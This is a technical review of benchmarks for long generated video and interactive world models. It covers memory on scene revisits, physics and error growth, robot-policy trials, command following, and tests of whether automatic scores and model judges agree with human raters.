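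Suppose the similarities are 0.80 for the revisit pairs, 0.60 for the gap-matched pairs and 0.95 for the short-range pairs. The revisit pairs score 0.20 higher than the gap-matched pairs, out of a possible 0.35, so the ratio is 0.57, which means the model recovered a good part of the scene.

In a nearly still video, the three values might be 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96. This video would rank far above the first on raw similarity. Its gain is only 0.01, which correctly reflects that the return had almost no effect. But the possible gain is only 0.02, so the ratio is 0.50, almost as high as for the first video. The ratio is also very unstable, because a 0.01 increase in revisit similarity would raise it to 1.00, while the same increase would raise the first video's ratio by only 0.03.

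Gu and colleagues recognise this weakness and recommend reading the ratio together with the gain and the denominator. Their method for ranking models also reduces the problem, because they average the gains and the denominators over many videos before dividing. Combining the two examples this way gives 0.21/0.37, or 0.57, so the nearly still video has little influence. Averaging doesn't help if most of a model's videos are nearly still.

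A milder version of the problem may affect the published results. On one measure of whether two frames show the same scene, HY-WorldPlay (the video model of HY-World 1.5) and Matrix-Game 3.0 had almost identical gains, 0.146 and 0.145, but their ratios were 0.73 and 0.45. HY-WorldPlay's picture moved about half as much from frame to frame as Matrix-Game 3.0's, which would make its distant frames more alike and the denominator of its ratio smaller.

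The overall ratio covers 11 measures in five equally weighted groups. The first three assess the picture's appearance, whether the scene is the same place, and whether its objects are still there. The fourth matches small details, such as the corners of a window, to check that their positions fit together. In the fifth, a model judge rates whether the two frames show the same scene in the same state, without being told which kind of pair they are.

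### Four ways to remember a place

The table gives the overall ratios and the average motion between neighbouring frames. Gu and colleagues include WonderWorld as a reference point, since it isn't a video model in the same sense as the others.

| Model | Source of information about earlier views | Overall ratio | Motion (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WonderWorld | Stored 3D scene | 1.510 | not given |
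| DreamX-World-Memo | Retrieval by camera view | 0.706 | 2.17 |
| HY-WorldPlay | Retrieval by camera view | 0.485 | 1.04 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Retrieval by camera view | 0.403 | 2.20 |
| Lyra 2.0 | Retrieval by 3D geometry | 0.310 | 2.03 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | Raw context | 0.141 | 2.48 |
| LingBot-World | Raw context | 0.100 | 2.70 |
| SANA-WM | Recurrent state | 0.016 | 1.31 |

A model that uses raw context has no memory beyond its context window, so once the first view of a room has left the window, the model can't use it to generate the room again.

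A model with retrieval keeps an archive of earlier frames and looks up the ones it needs, usually those whose field of view overlaps the view it is about to generate. Lyra 2.0 also estimates the 3D shape of the scene in each frame to find relevant frames and match parts of them to their positions in the new one. The archive can cover the whole video, but the lookup depends on knowing where the camera is, and an archived frame may already contain errors.

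A recurrent state is a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates as it generates video. Using it takes the same amount of compute after a minute as after a second, but it has to summarise more content in the same space as the video gets longer. SANA-WM combines a recurrent state with ordinary attention.

A system that stores a 3D model of the place renders each view from it, so the same camera position gives the same picture every time. This also explains why WonderWorld's ratio can exceed 1. Its revisit pairs can be almost identical, while the camera has usually moved a little between the frames of a short-range pair.

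The four retrieval models rank above the three other video models. Size can't explain this by itself, because the two LingBot models have 14 billion parameters and two of the retrieval models have 5 billion. But the models also differ in training data and method, and Gu and colleagues say that their ranking doesn't show that retrieval causes the better results. Only one model in the test has a recurrent state, so its low score is little evidence about such states in general. The Alibaba team that created the benchmark also made the top-ranked video model. Switching retrieval on and off within one model would be a much better test of its effect.

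WorldRoamBench's results give less reason to trust retrieval over longer periods. HY-World 1.5, Matrix-Game 3.0 and Lyra 2.0 all retrieve earlier frames, but their memory scores fell by 51%, 59% and 27% from short to long videos. DreamX-World-Memo, which WorldRoamBench didn't include, also did much worse on R2M-Bench's loop than on its two simpler routes.

### Does the correction agree with human judgement?

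Gu and colleagues had six people rate 210 of the videos from 1 to 3 for consistency on return, amount of motion and camera control. The overall ratio had a rank correlation of 0.547 with the consistency ratings. Raw similarity had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.594.

The real gap is probably larger, because Gu and colleagues calculated the two figures differently. The 0.594 for raw similarity is an average of separate correlations, one for each measure. For the ratio's 0.547, they first combined the measures into one score per video, which usually cancels some of the noise and raises the correlation. The ratio's correlation is 0.480 when calculated the same way as the one for raw similarity.

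Gu and colleagues argue that raw similarity agrees with people partly because slow videos are easier to match. Raw similarity had a correlation of −0.336 with the human ratings of motion, compared with −0.151 for the overall ratio. But motion doesn't fully explain why raw similarity agrees with people more than the ratio does. After they adjusted for motion, camera control and route, the correlation with consistency was still 0.221 for raw similarity and 0.106 for the ratio. One possible reason is that the ratio depends on three measured similarities instead of one, so it picks up more random error.

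Agreement with the raters may also be the wrong standard here. They judged consistency, and a room that never leaves the picture can be perfectly consistent without testing the model's memory. The raters also didn't agree closely with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.339 for consistency, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance.

Other checks support the correction more directly. Within each model's videos, measured motion had an average correlation of −0.207 with raw similarity and 0.072 with the ratio. When Gu and colleagues blurred a set of fast-moving videos, raw SSIM between first visit and return rose from 0.452 to 0.550, presumably because blurred frames have less detail to differ in. MemoryGain rose only from 0.044 to 0.053, but both scores increased by about a fifth, so subtracting the baseline doesn't fully remove the advantage of blur.

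### The puzzle of SANA-WM

SANA-WM scored 59.2 for first-person memory in WorldRoamBench, fifth of 12 models. In R2M-Bench it came last, with a ratio of 0.016. The scales aren't comparable, since even the worst model in WorldRoamBench scored 33, but the rankings also conflict. The benchmarks share six models, and the five other than SANA-WM are in the same order in both except for Lyra 2.0, which drops from first to third. Something specific to SANA-WM seems to cause the disagreement.

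R2M-Bench's correction for still videos doesn't explain this, because SANA-WM also had the worst average rank for raw similarity, even though its picture moved less than that of any other model except HY-WorldPlay. The choice of version doesn't explain it either. The version that scored 59.2 processes all the frames within a generation window together, but the sequential version, SANA-WM-AR, scored higher, at 64.5.

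A more likely reason is that WorldRoamBench's memory score measures only shape. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, SANA-WM returns to an alley and generates different murals and shopfronts. An alley with new shopfronts can have almost the same shape, but most of R2M-Bench's measures depend on how it looks, including the geometric ones, which first have to find matching details. However, Xu and colleagues present the alley as a case of bad memory, so the example shows that SANA-WM changes how places look, but not that the point-cloud score fails to detect this.

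Poor control could also contribute, because SANA-WM ranked 11th of 12 at following commands. R2M-Bench picks its revisit pairs from the commanded route. If the camera misses its target, the two frames show different places, and the ratio can be near zero even if the model can reproduce both. WorldRoamBench penalizes such misses less because it splits the video according to the camera's actual movement and then aligns the two clouds.

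Poor control might even have raised the WorldRoamBench score by keeping the camera close to where it started. SANA-WM had its lowest memory score (46.5) and its highest command score (79.3) in middle-length videos. Its memory and command scores were 70.8 and 67.9 in short videos, and 61.0 and 64.1 in long ones. This is only weak evidence, because the two scores come from different videos and SANA-WM-AR shows no such pattern.

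The evidence isn't enough to determine how much each of these factors matters. Applying both scores to the same SANA-WM videos would show whether the model keeps shapes but changes appearances. Choosing R2M-Bench's pairs by estimated rather than commanded camera position would show how much of the low ratio comes from poor camera control.

### Tests with a known answer

All the comparisons so far measure the model against its own first view. Ye and colleagues also test models against recordings from Unreal Engine 5, a program for building video games. A person moves through a 3D scene while the program records the video and every command. The model receives the first part of the recording and the remaining commands, and must generate the rest of the video. In the first-person tests, the first part averages about 1,100 frames (46 seconds at 24 frames per second) and the rest about 3,400 frames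 (142 seconds).

Because the scene exists in the engine, every moment has a correct picture. A model can't get a good score by freezing unless the engine's camera also stands still. But Ye and colleagues again measure the average squared difference between pixels, which, like PSNR, penalises plausible guesses about places the model has never seen.

Another problem is that the recordings include different turning speeds, such as 0.7 and 1.4 degrees per frame. If a model turns at the faster speed when the slower one is correct, it is 17 degrees off after one second, so its frames won't match the recording even if it reproduces the room perfectly.

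*SceneMemBench* (2026) uses real histories to help separate forgetting from error accumulation. In its "continued rollout" test, the model receives the correct history and generates only the short return, which the benchmark compares with the correct frames. In the "full rollout" test, the model generates the whole trip from a single view, and the benchmark compares the result with that view. A model that does well with the correct history but badly on its own is probably suffering from errors in its generated frames or from poor control, while one that fails even with the correct history can't retain or use it.

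The benchmark also varies how the camera returns. The camera may reverse a rotation, or it may continue through a full circle and reach the original view without retracing its path. In two other types of return, it shows earlier content from a new viewpoint, for example by moving forward and looking back. A model that only copies an old frame would fail these two types, because no old frame shows the required view.

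### When the scene should have changed

A place should sometimes look different when the camera returns to it. If a tap is running into a glass when the camera turns away, the glass should be fuller when it comes back. According to Liu and colleagues, models with moving objects commonly update only what is in view, so everything else effectively stops. WonderWorld, which had the best ratio in R2M-Bench, generates scenes that stay frozen after each interaction.

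Tests of revisit consistency can favour models that restore things that should have changed. *LiveWorld* (2026) criticises *MIND* for defining memory as keeping objects and layouts "unchanged", because this penalises natural change. A retrieval model that restores the half-empty glass would do well under that definition. R2M-Bench has a similar limit, as Gu and colleagues say it excludes scenes that are meant to change.

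*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) introduces STEVO-Bench, which tests processes such as pouring water and melting ice. Partway through, the camera turns away, an object blocks the view or the light goes out. The benchmark then checks whether the process continued, the result is physically plausible and the rest of the scene stayed coherent. Blocking the view or switching off the light reduces the effect of control errors, because the camera doesn't have to return to its earlier position.

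The benchmark in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tests whether the state of an event survives when the camera moves away and returns. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers changing events as well as people, objects and places. *MBench* (2026) covers both interactive models and models that make long videos from text. It reports that current systems have trouble keeping objects stable, restoring layouts and handling changes that happen outside the picture.

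These tests are harder to score because the correct picture differs from the earlier one. *World Observer* (2026) points out that several of them, including STEVO-Bench, rely on a model judge to decide whether an object's reappearance looks natural. Suppose a cyclist rides out of view to the left and the camera turns to follow five seconds later. A cyclist 10 metres away and one 30 metres away may look equally natural, but at a steady speed only one can be in the right place. A judge that sees only the video can't always tell which. A game engine could, because it can calculate the cyclist's position even when the camera points elsewhere.

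## Tests of physics and response to commands over a minute

Physical errors in a long video may compound or occur at a steady rate. If a ball gains energy at every bounce, the error compounds. When each bounce goes 5% higher than the last, the tenth reaches 1.63 times the height of the drop, because each bounce builds on the one before. If a character walks through a wall and then carries on normally, the error is isolated. If such errors are just as likely in the first ten seconds as in the last ten, they occur at a steady rate.

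When testing a model, researchers can measure a steady error rate as well with many short clips as with a few long videos, and with less computation, but short clips will underestimate an error that compounds.

Counting how many videos contain an error can't show whether a model gets worse over time or makes errors at a constant rate. Suppose a character meets a wall every six seconds and has a 10% chance of walking through each one. A 12-second video with two walls then has a 19% chance of at least one error, and a 60-second video with ten walls has a 65% chance, although the model never gets worse. To detect a change, a test has to either score the same type of event early and late, for example by placing identical walls 5 and 55 seconds into the walk, or compare the rollout with a simulator's record at each time step.

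### WorldRoamBench's physics tests

WorldRoamBench has 147 physics cases, 76 of them in first-person view. Xu and colleagues first remove runs without usable motion, because a camera that never moves can't pass through an obstacle. In first-person videos, the camera must move far enough in response to the command. Third-person videos must pass the tracking test used for the identity scores. A character who stands still would pass both this test and the test for walking through obstacles, but a check of the characters' speeds found no such cases.

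The remaining runs count toward one of three scores:

- **Mechanics** covers walking through solid objects (58 cases), collisions, gravity, and surfaces that should change on contact, such as snow that should hold footprints. Each case is a pass or a fail. In first-person view, a program reconstructs the camera's path and checks whether the obstacle affected it. In third-person view, a model judge finds the critical moment and examines it closely.
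- **Optics** covers reflections and shadows, which a model judge also assesses.
- **3D consistency** compares landmarks in the generated frames with views of the same scene from a 3D engine, to see whether the space stays rigid as the camera moves through it.

The table gives first-person results for eight of the 12 models.

| Model | Mechanics | Optics | 3D consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 61.5 | 60.6 | 77.9 |
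| Happy Oyster | 45.5 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Yume 1.5 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 25.3 |
| SANA-WM-AR | 6.4 | 41.2 | 21.1 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 4.8 | 69.1 | 80.7 |
| SANA-WM | 3.2 | 44.7 | 4.2 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 72.5 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 59.5 |

Every open model scored below 8 on mechanics. At most 55 of the first-person cases test mechanics, so none of these models passed more than four. With so few cases, the 16-point difference between Genie 3 and Happy Oyster could be due to chance, but the gap between those two and the open models is much too large to be. Lyra 2.0 had the best scores for optics and 3D consistency, so a model can render consistent geometry and lighting and still fail to make walls solid.

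Part of the gap may come from how the models receive commands. Eight of the ten open models receive them at least partly as a camera path, and a path that leads through a wall is in effect an instruction to cross it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Matrix-Game 2.0, which takes only key presses, also scored zero.

The gap is also much smaller in third-person view. The three open models that can generate it scored 35 to 41 on mechanics, against 52.1 for Happy Oyster and 70.7 for Genie 3. HY-World 1.5 scored 0 in first person and 41.2 in third. But the test uses different cases and evidence for the two views, and fewer than half of HY-World 1.5's third-person videos passed the tracking test.

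Even Genie 3 seems to rely partly on visual associations. Xu and colleagues observed that the viewer in its videos walked through walls less often when the first-person view included a held object, such as a weapon or a cup. Stating in the prompt that the viewer was human didn't fully remove the difference.

The 3D score may miss the worst failures. If a landmark looks too different from the reference, the program treats it as a wrong match and leaves it out, so a wall distorted beyond recognition might not lower the score.

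These results cannot show whether physical errors become more common with time, because every physics run lasts 60 seconds and gets a single score. Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the cases at several lengths. Some evidence may already exist, because the judge records when each third-person event happens. Comparing early and late events of the same type could give preliminary evidence, although the scenes would also differ.

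### Error against a simulator's record

*MotionCore* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, November 2026) combines a learned simulator of solid objects with an ordinary video generator. The simulator predicts where each object will move, and the system converts this prediction into a depth video to guide the generator. On 81 five-second videos, a physics score out of 100 rose from 20.1 to 30.3 for a small generator and from 39.4 to 44.6 for a much larger one.

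They also published an error curve, but it covers only 20 steps, or a third of a second, in 16 test scenes. The position error averaged 0.52 times an object's radius over those steps and was 0.97 times the radius at the last step. The growth was close to linear, since the last value was 1.87 times the average and linear growth from zero would make it 1.90 times. The curve measures the simulator's positions, not the finished video, and comes from a small trial with only 50 training updates. Wang, Gong and colleagues call stable physical control over long periods an open goal.

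A cleaner experiment uses identical balls that bounce around a two-dimensional box without friction. Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, trained video models on clips of a few dozen frames from an exact simulator and measured two kinds of error:

- **Global error** is the average distance between each generated ball and its correct position. It includes everything the model has got wrong so far.
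- **Local error** restarts the simulator from the positions and speeds in the generated video five frames earlier, then compares the result with the current frame. Older mistakes no longer count.

The ball that bounces too high would break the rule by the same 5% at each bounce, so its local error would stay constant while its global error kept growing. Measuring both errors makes it possible to see that an unchanging fault can have compounding effects.

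With five balls, local error rose with clip length in models that generated the whole clip at once, but stayed low and nearly flat in models that generated it in order. With one ball, both kinds of model stayed accurate at every length, so the whole-clip models had trouble with chains of collisions between balls, not with length itself. In their clips, balls sometimes passed through each other, merged, split in two or swapped colours. This also happened in the sequential models' clips, but much less often.

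Diaz Chao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of successive calculations each model can make. Each collision depends on the one before, so a long chain of collisions can require more successive calculations than one pass through a network's fixed number of layers provides. A sequential model makes new passes for each piece. Extra denoising steps beyond about 50 gave no consistent benefit.

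In this case, generating the video piece by piece reduced physical errors. The flat local error is consistent with new mistakes appearing at a steady rate, but the balls could still end up far from their correct positions. The local error is also an average over each clip, so it doesn't directly compare the beginning of a clip with its end.

Error can fall with time when the scene becomes easier to predict. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four world models in simple, isolated environments. MoSim was accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The other three models' errors changed less as the rollouts got longer. On a task with a spinning object, error decreased, probably because the object came to rest. Comparing early and late error without accounting for the scene would make this look like an improvement in the model.

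Errors of the same size can also take different forms. *LeHami* (2026) separates error into a constant offset, a wrong amount of variation and a loss of correlation with the true motion. In a simulated mass on a spring, two models' predictions had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true motion but varied too little. This lack of variation accounted for 79% and 83% of their position error. In simulations of pendulums and other systems, most of the error came from loss of correlation. In a video, too little variation would look like a swing that is too small, and loss of correlation would look like a swing that is out of step.

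The most thorough measurements of error growth come from *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), which examined networks that predict 45 numbers describing a walking robot, such as its speed and joint angles, instead of images. To measure whether errors grow, Singh started two copies of a network from almost identical internal states, gave them the same commands, and tracked the gap between them. A widening gap means L in the error recurrence is effectively above 1. The length of the training rollouts determined whether a network amplified or damped its own errors.

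As in the fluid simulations of Sankaran and colleagues, one-step accuracy was a poor guide to longer rollouts. Networks trained only to predict the next step were better at predicting one step ahead than networks trained on their own eight-step rollouts. But after 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, the networks trained on rollouts were better in all ten test recordings. Singh also tested a network after removing 30% of its weights. The network kept 90% of its advantage over a forecast of no change at one step, but only 39% after two seconds.

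These experiments show that physical errors can compound, level off or shrink, but they are all too short or too simple to show which happens in a minute of generated video. The game-engine recordings in *MIND* last more than two minutes, but the benchmark's pixel comparison can't separate physical mistakes from other errors. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) lists as an open question whether the growth of rollout error can be bounded.

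### Physics scores for ordinary video

Most generated scenes have no simulator record, so researchers rely on general scores for physical plausibility. *Kairos* (2026) applied the same benchmark to videos of 5 and 15 seconds. The comparison models scored noticeably lower at 15 seconds on picture quality and on measures specific to each subject area. The drop is consistent with errors compounding, but a longer video also has more time for isolated errors.

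*Distilling Physical Priors into Streaming World Models* (2026) reports that, over 15 to 20 seconds, Self Forcing and Rolling Forcing often generated the first event but missed what should follow from it. For instance, a collision didn't set nearby objects moving, or fog stopped spreading. At 15 seconds, the paper's method scored 2.0 and 2.6 points higher than these models on physical common sense. A missing consequence may come from a single failure, when movement should have passed to the next object, rather than from an error that grew over time.

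Newer tests identify the type of error more precisely, but not its timing. *PVBench* (2026) evaluates 46 aspects of a video, including direct measurements of objects and checks of conservation laws. *LikePhys* (2025) includes bounces that gain energy, but its simulated videos have only 60 frames, and each faulty video contains a single violation. *PhyProbe* (2026) warns that its score may miss violations that are very brief or emerge only over a long period, both of which can occur in a minute-long video.

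### Driving and robot trials

Another way to test a world model is to let a driving program or a robot's control program act inside it. The program chooses an action, the model generates what the cameras would show next, and the program responds to that, so errors in the generated video can affect what the program does.

In *WorldLens* (2025), a driving program completed between 6.9% and 13.5% of its planned route, depending on which of five generated worlds it drove in. These results are very poor, but they don't show that errors compounded, because a car with the same chance of failing on every stretch of road would also usually stop early. Researchers would need to know whether the chance of failure rises with the distance already driven, and to separate faults in the generated world from bad decisions by the driving program.

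Generated videos of robot trials can be checked against a stronger reference, because researchers can run the same control program, called a policy, on a real robot. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six policies on 90 matched sessions each. A model judged success from the generated videos, and the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 for a sequential model trained partly on its own output. The correlation was 0.95 in *ProWorld* (2026), with three policies and four tasks, and 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026), with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy.

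A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted success rates are right. If four policies succeed 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, predictions of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% correlate perfectly with the actual rates, even though the first three are too high.

Video models tend to make robot policies look more successful than they are. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated outcomes with a simulator's for 240 sequences of robot actions. Its baseline model often showed a successful grasp where the actual grasp had failed. According to the fitted line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks look easier than they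 were, though there were only five real trials per task and policy.

False successes can reverse a ranking if they favour one policy over another. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies for 40 frames at a time inside five world models. In one setting, a policy called Octo ranked above one called OpenVLA in some of the models but below it on the real robot.

These trials usually give one result per run, so they don't show when the error began. *WoVR* (2026) comes closest to comparing the same event early and late in a rollout. In the paper's example, when the rollout begins at the start of the task, the model has to generate a long lead-up before the robot touches anything, and it then shows a success where the real robot failed. The model correctly shows the failure when the rollout begins from a recorded state just before contact. This difference would be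 expected if errors compound, but one chosen example doesn't show how often it happens.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a useful simulator either. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a released robot model, and all of them predicted more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But policies trained inside 13 of the copies failed in a separate physics simulator, while policies trained inside the original could walk.

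### Key presses and whole paths

A model can also drift in its response to commands. WorldRoamBench measures this both key by key and over the whole path. For each group of four frames, a program estimates how the camera moved and converts the movement into a command, such as "forward" or "turn left". Per-key accuracy is the share of frames in which the estimated command exactly matches the player's. A more lenient version also accepts partial matches, such as when the camera moves forward as requested but also turns.

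The path score compares the camera's route with an ideal one:

path score = 1 − ½ × (position error / path length + direction error / total rotation)

Both errors are averages along the route, and minimum values for path length and rotation keep very small movements from distorting the result. In Xu and colleagues' example, the camera moves forward for 300 frames and drifts slightly to one side. The position term is 0.014 and the direction term is 0.041, so the path score is 0.973.

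The table gives first-person results, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Per-key accuracy | Including partial matches | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World | 91.2 | 94.4 | 86.8 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 90.9 | 93.8 | 87.8 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 88.8 | 94.5 | 90.8 |
| Happy Oyster | 85.9 | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| Genie 3 | 62.0 | 78.1 | 88.8 |
| minWM | 46.2 | 53.2 | 83.0 |

Genie 3 and Happy Oyster have the same path score, although their per-key accuracy differs by 24 points. According to Xu and colleagues, late responses, brief stalls and over-corrections can cancel out over a whole path. Suppose a player holds the forward key for ten seconds, but the camera doesn't move for the first three. Per-key accuracy would be 70%, but the path would still be a straight line.

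The path score is also designed to ignore some of these faults. The ideal route usually has the same length as the model's own, and the program compares points at equal fractions of the way along each, so moving the camera at half the expected speed does not lower the score. This allows a fair comparison between models with different walking speeds, but a player would notice a three-second delay.

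Delays can't account for all of Genie 3's errors. In about 16% of frames, the camera carried out only part of the command or added an unrequested movement. Another 22% didn't match the command at all. Testing Genie 3 through its website might have added some delay, but Happy Oyster did much better under the same conditions.

Control also seems to get worse during long videos. Accuracy, counting partial matches, averaged 85.2% in 15-second videos, 86.1% in 30-second videos and 79.6% in 60-second ones. Between 15-second and 60-second videos, LingBot-World 2.0's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.1%, while HY-World 1.5's fell from 97.9% to 74.7%. If the first 15 seconds of HY-World 1.5's 60-second videos were as accurate as its 15-second videos, accuracy over the remaining 45 seconds was about 67%.

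A fixed delay in responding to commands would have made accuracy rise with length, because the videos contain zero, one or two changes of command whatever their length. A one-second delay after each of two changes takes up 13% of a 15-second video but only 3% of a 60-second one. The decline in accuracy is therefore fairly good evidence that some models respond less reliably as a run goes on. It isn't conclusive, because the mix of commands differed between lengths. Camera movement may also be harder to estimate once the picture has decayed, and HY-World 1.5's picture quality fell sharply too.

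Correct physics can lower a model's score for following commands. Suppose a player holds the forward key for ten seconds, and a wall stands four seconds away. If the model stops the camera at the wall, only 40% of the frames show forward movement, compared with 100% if it lets the camera pass through. Many path tests also compare the camera with a route of fixed length that continues beyond the wall, so a stopped camera falls further behind every second. WorldRoamBench's path score mostly avoids this penalty by adjusting the length of the ideal route, but it still penalizes a camera that slides along the wall, because its direction of movement has changed.

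Xu and colleagues limit this conflict between following commands and obeying physics by testing commands in open spaces and sending the camera toward walls only in the physics tests. Matrix-Game 3.0 has the highest overall score for following commands but a zero for mechanics, while Genie 3 ranks eighth for commands and first for mechanics. The conflict probably doesn't explain Genie 3's missed key presses, because the command tests should contain few walls to stop at.

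## Human raters, model judges and tests of the scores themselves

Researchers test automatic scores in two main ways. The first is to have people rate the same videos and measure how closely the score follows their ratings, usually with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the score and the ratings put the videos in the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The second is to damage a video in a known way and check whether its score falls. The damaged copy is almost certainly worse than the original, but this test covers only the faults that researchers thought to insert.

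### SLVMEval: damaged copies of real videos

*SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) applies damage tests to videos that average 19 minutes and run to almost three hours. It starts with human-made videos from Vript, a dataset that divides each video into captioned clips. Each video's joined captions serve as its prompt. A program then copies the video and inserts one type of fault, usually in five random clips.

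Four of the ten faults affect the picture. The program inverts and flattens the brightness, halves the resolution, applies a style such as watercolour, or replaces the background with a landscape photograph. The other six make the video contradict its prompt. The program erases an object, recolours one, freezes a clip on its middle frame, removes clips, mirrors clips whose captions mention left or right, or moves five consecutive clips elsewhere in the video.

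According to the supplement to *SLVMEval*, 736 crowd workers compared pairs of videos side by side, knowing which aspect to judge, and chose the better one. The interface then revealed the intended answer, and workers had to go to the damaged stretch before rating how clearly the damage showed. Five workers rated each pair. Matsuda and colleagues kept a pair only if none of the five thought the damage had failed completely and more of them called it clear than weak or partial. This left 2,472 of 4,239 pairs.

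The table shows the percentage of times people and five of the eight automatic evaluators chose the undamaged video. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open model Qwen3-VL acted as model judges. CLIPScore measures how well single frames match the prompt, and VideoScore is a model trained on human ratings of short videos.

| Inserted fault | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-VL | CLIPScore | VideoScore |
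|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted brightness | 97 | 90 | 84 | 56 | 56 | 53 |
| Lower resolution | 92 | 86 | 48 | 52 | 72 | 34 |
| Changed style | 95 | 89 | 78 | 55 | 53 | 66 |
| Replaced background | 95 | 99 | 95 | 50 | 69 | 71 |
| Erased object | 87 | 72 | 67 | 39 | 76 | 66 |
| Recoloured object | 97 | 84 | 69 | 49 | 66 | 34 |
| Frozen clips | 96 | 35 | 32 | 50 | 52 | 49 |
| Removed clips | 85 | 51 | 46 | 53 | 57 | 35 |
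| Mirrored clips | 88 | 60 | 51 | 52 | 55 | 50 |
| Moved clips | 87 | 50 | 44 | 50 | 51 | 46 |

The other three evaluators are versions of the model judges that compare written captions instead of frames. The Qwen3-VL version had the best automatic results on frozen clips (53%) and moved clips (56%), but both are close to chance. The GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini versions scored 41% to 44% on both faults.

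GPT-5's limited input partly explains its failure on frozen clips. The full videos were too long for it, so it received only the central frame of each clip that a program had detected. A frozen clip consists entirely of copies of its central frame, so the frames from the original and damaged videos would have been almost identical. But 35% is well below chance, so some difference between them must have led GPT-5 to prefer the damaged copy. A preference for whichever video came first can't explain this, because GPT-5 judged every pair in both orders.

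With moved clips, however, GPT-5 did receive the evidence, because the sampled frames were in the wrong order and the prompt gave the right order, but it still did no better than guessing.

The human figures overstate how well workers noticed the damage. A worker who notices nothing still has a 50% chance of being right, so 85% accuracy on removed clips means that workers noticed the fault in only about 70% of pairs. They also had an undamaged copy for comparison, which nobody checking a generated video has. Matsuda and colleagues had already dropped the pairs in which workers couldn't clearly see the damage. When the damage was lower resolution, at least one of the five workers saw no damage in 243 of 446 pairs, even after the interface had taken them to the right place.

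Most automatic evaluators became less accurate as the videos got longer. In Matsuda and colleagues' figures, human accuracy fell significantly with length for five of the ten faults and GPT-5's for three, although they describe human accuracy as relatively stable.

This benchmark's main limit for drift is that its faults are abrupt. A damaged clip sits between two clean ones, while drift may change every frame slightly for a minute. The benchmark also has no fault in which a person turns into someone else. Failing the benchmark is strong evidence against an evaluator, but passing it wouldn't show that the evaluator can detect slow change.

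### Are short-video and long-video quality separate?

In *Long-CODE*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that scores for short clips can't capture what makes a long video good. They treat a long video as a sequence of shots. A typical short-video score averages the ratings of individual shots, so reordering the shots doesn't change the score. But the story, cause and effect, and the characters' identities depend on how the shots relate to each other. Tang and colleagues therefore call the two kinds of quality "orthogonal". They state as a proposition that the two scores have zero mutual information, meaning that one gives no information about the other.

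The averaging argument proves only that such a score can't detect shuffled shots. Mutual information also depends on the collection of videos. Suppose half of them come from a strong model that makes attractive shots and coherent stories, and half from a weak model that makes neither. You can then tell from either score which model made the video, and so what the other score is. The mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, the highest possible value for two equally likely outcomes. The proposition can hold only if good shots and good stories occur independently, which is the point in question.

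Tang and colleagues also ran four damage tests on 100 real videos:

- **Shuffle** puts some of the video's 10-second blocks in a random order.
- **Replace** swaps blocks for the most similar ones from other videos.
- **Edition** changes a character's identity, for example from a man to a woman, but keeps the layout and movement.
- **Synthesis** replaces blocks with newly generated, surreal versions.

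A score fails a test if it rises as the damage increases, or if a straight-line fit explains less than 60% of its variation. VideoBench, which uses a model judge, failed on out-of-order blocks because its score rose. VBench failed on replaced blocks, and VideoScore2, another model judge, failed on surreal blocks. VideoQA, in which a model answers questions about the story, failed on both. VideoText, which compares each shot with its description, failed on changed identities.

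These results show that every established score misses some kind of fault, but not that all of them miss every long-range fault. A score could also pass by luck, because shuffling had only three strengths. If its averages at those strengths were pure noise, it would still pass about one time in five.

The human ratings are more informative. Six models each generated 100 videos of one to two minutes, and eight people rated every video for its story, cause and effect, and consistency of identity. They were told not to judge picture quality. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the ratings, first over all 600 videos and then among videos from a single model.

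| Score | All videos | Within one model |
|---|---|---|
| VBench | −0.02 | −0.17 to 0.01 |
| VideoScore2 | −0.01 | −0.16 to 0.06 |
| VideoQA | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.13 |
| VideoText | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.20 |
| VideoBench | 0.37 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Long-CODE | 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.84 |

With 600 videos, unrelated scores would usually have a correlation between −0.08 and 0.08. The correlation for VBench's overall score is within that range, but those for its motion smoothness score (0.14) and for VideoBench are outside it.

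A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that the two qualities are independent. The raters were told to ignore picture quality, and VBench may measure it poorly. A proper test would have people rate both qualities in the same videos.

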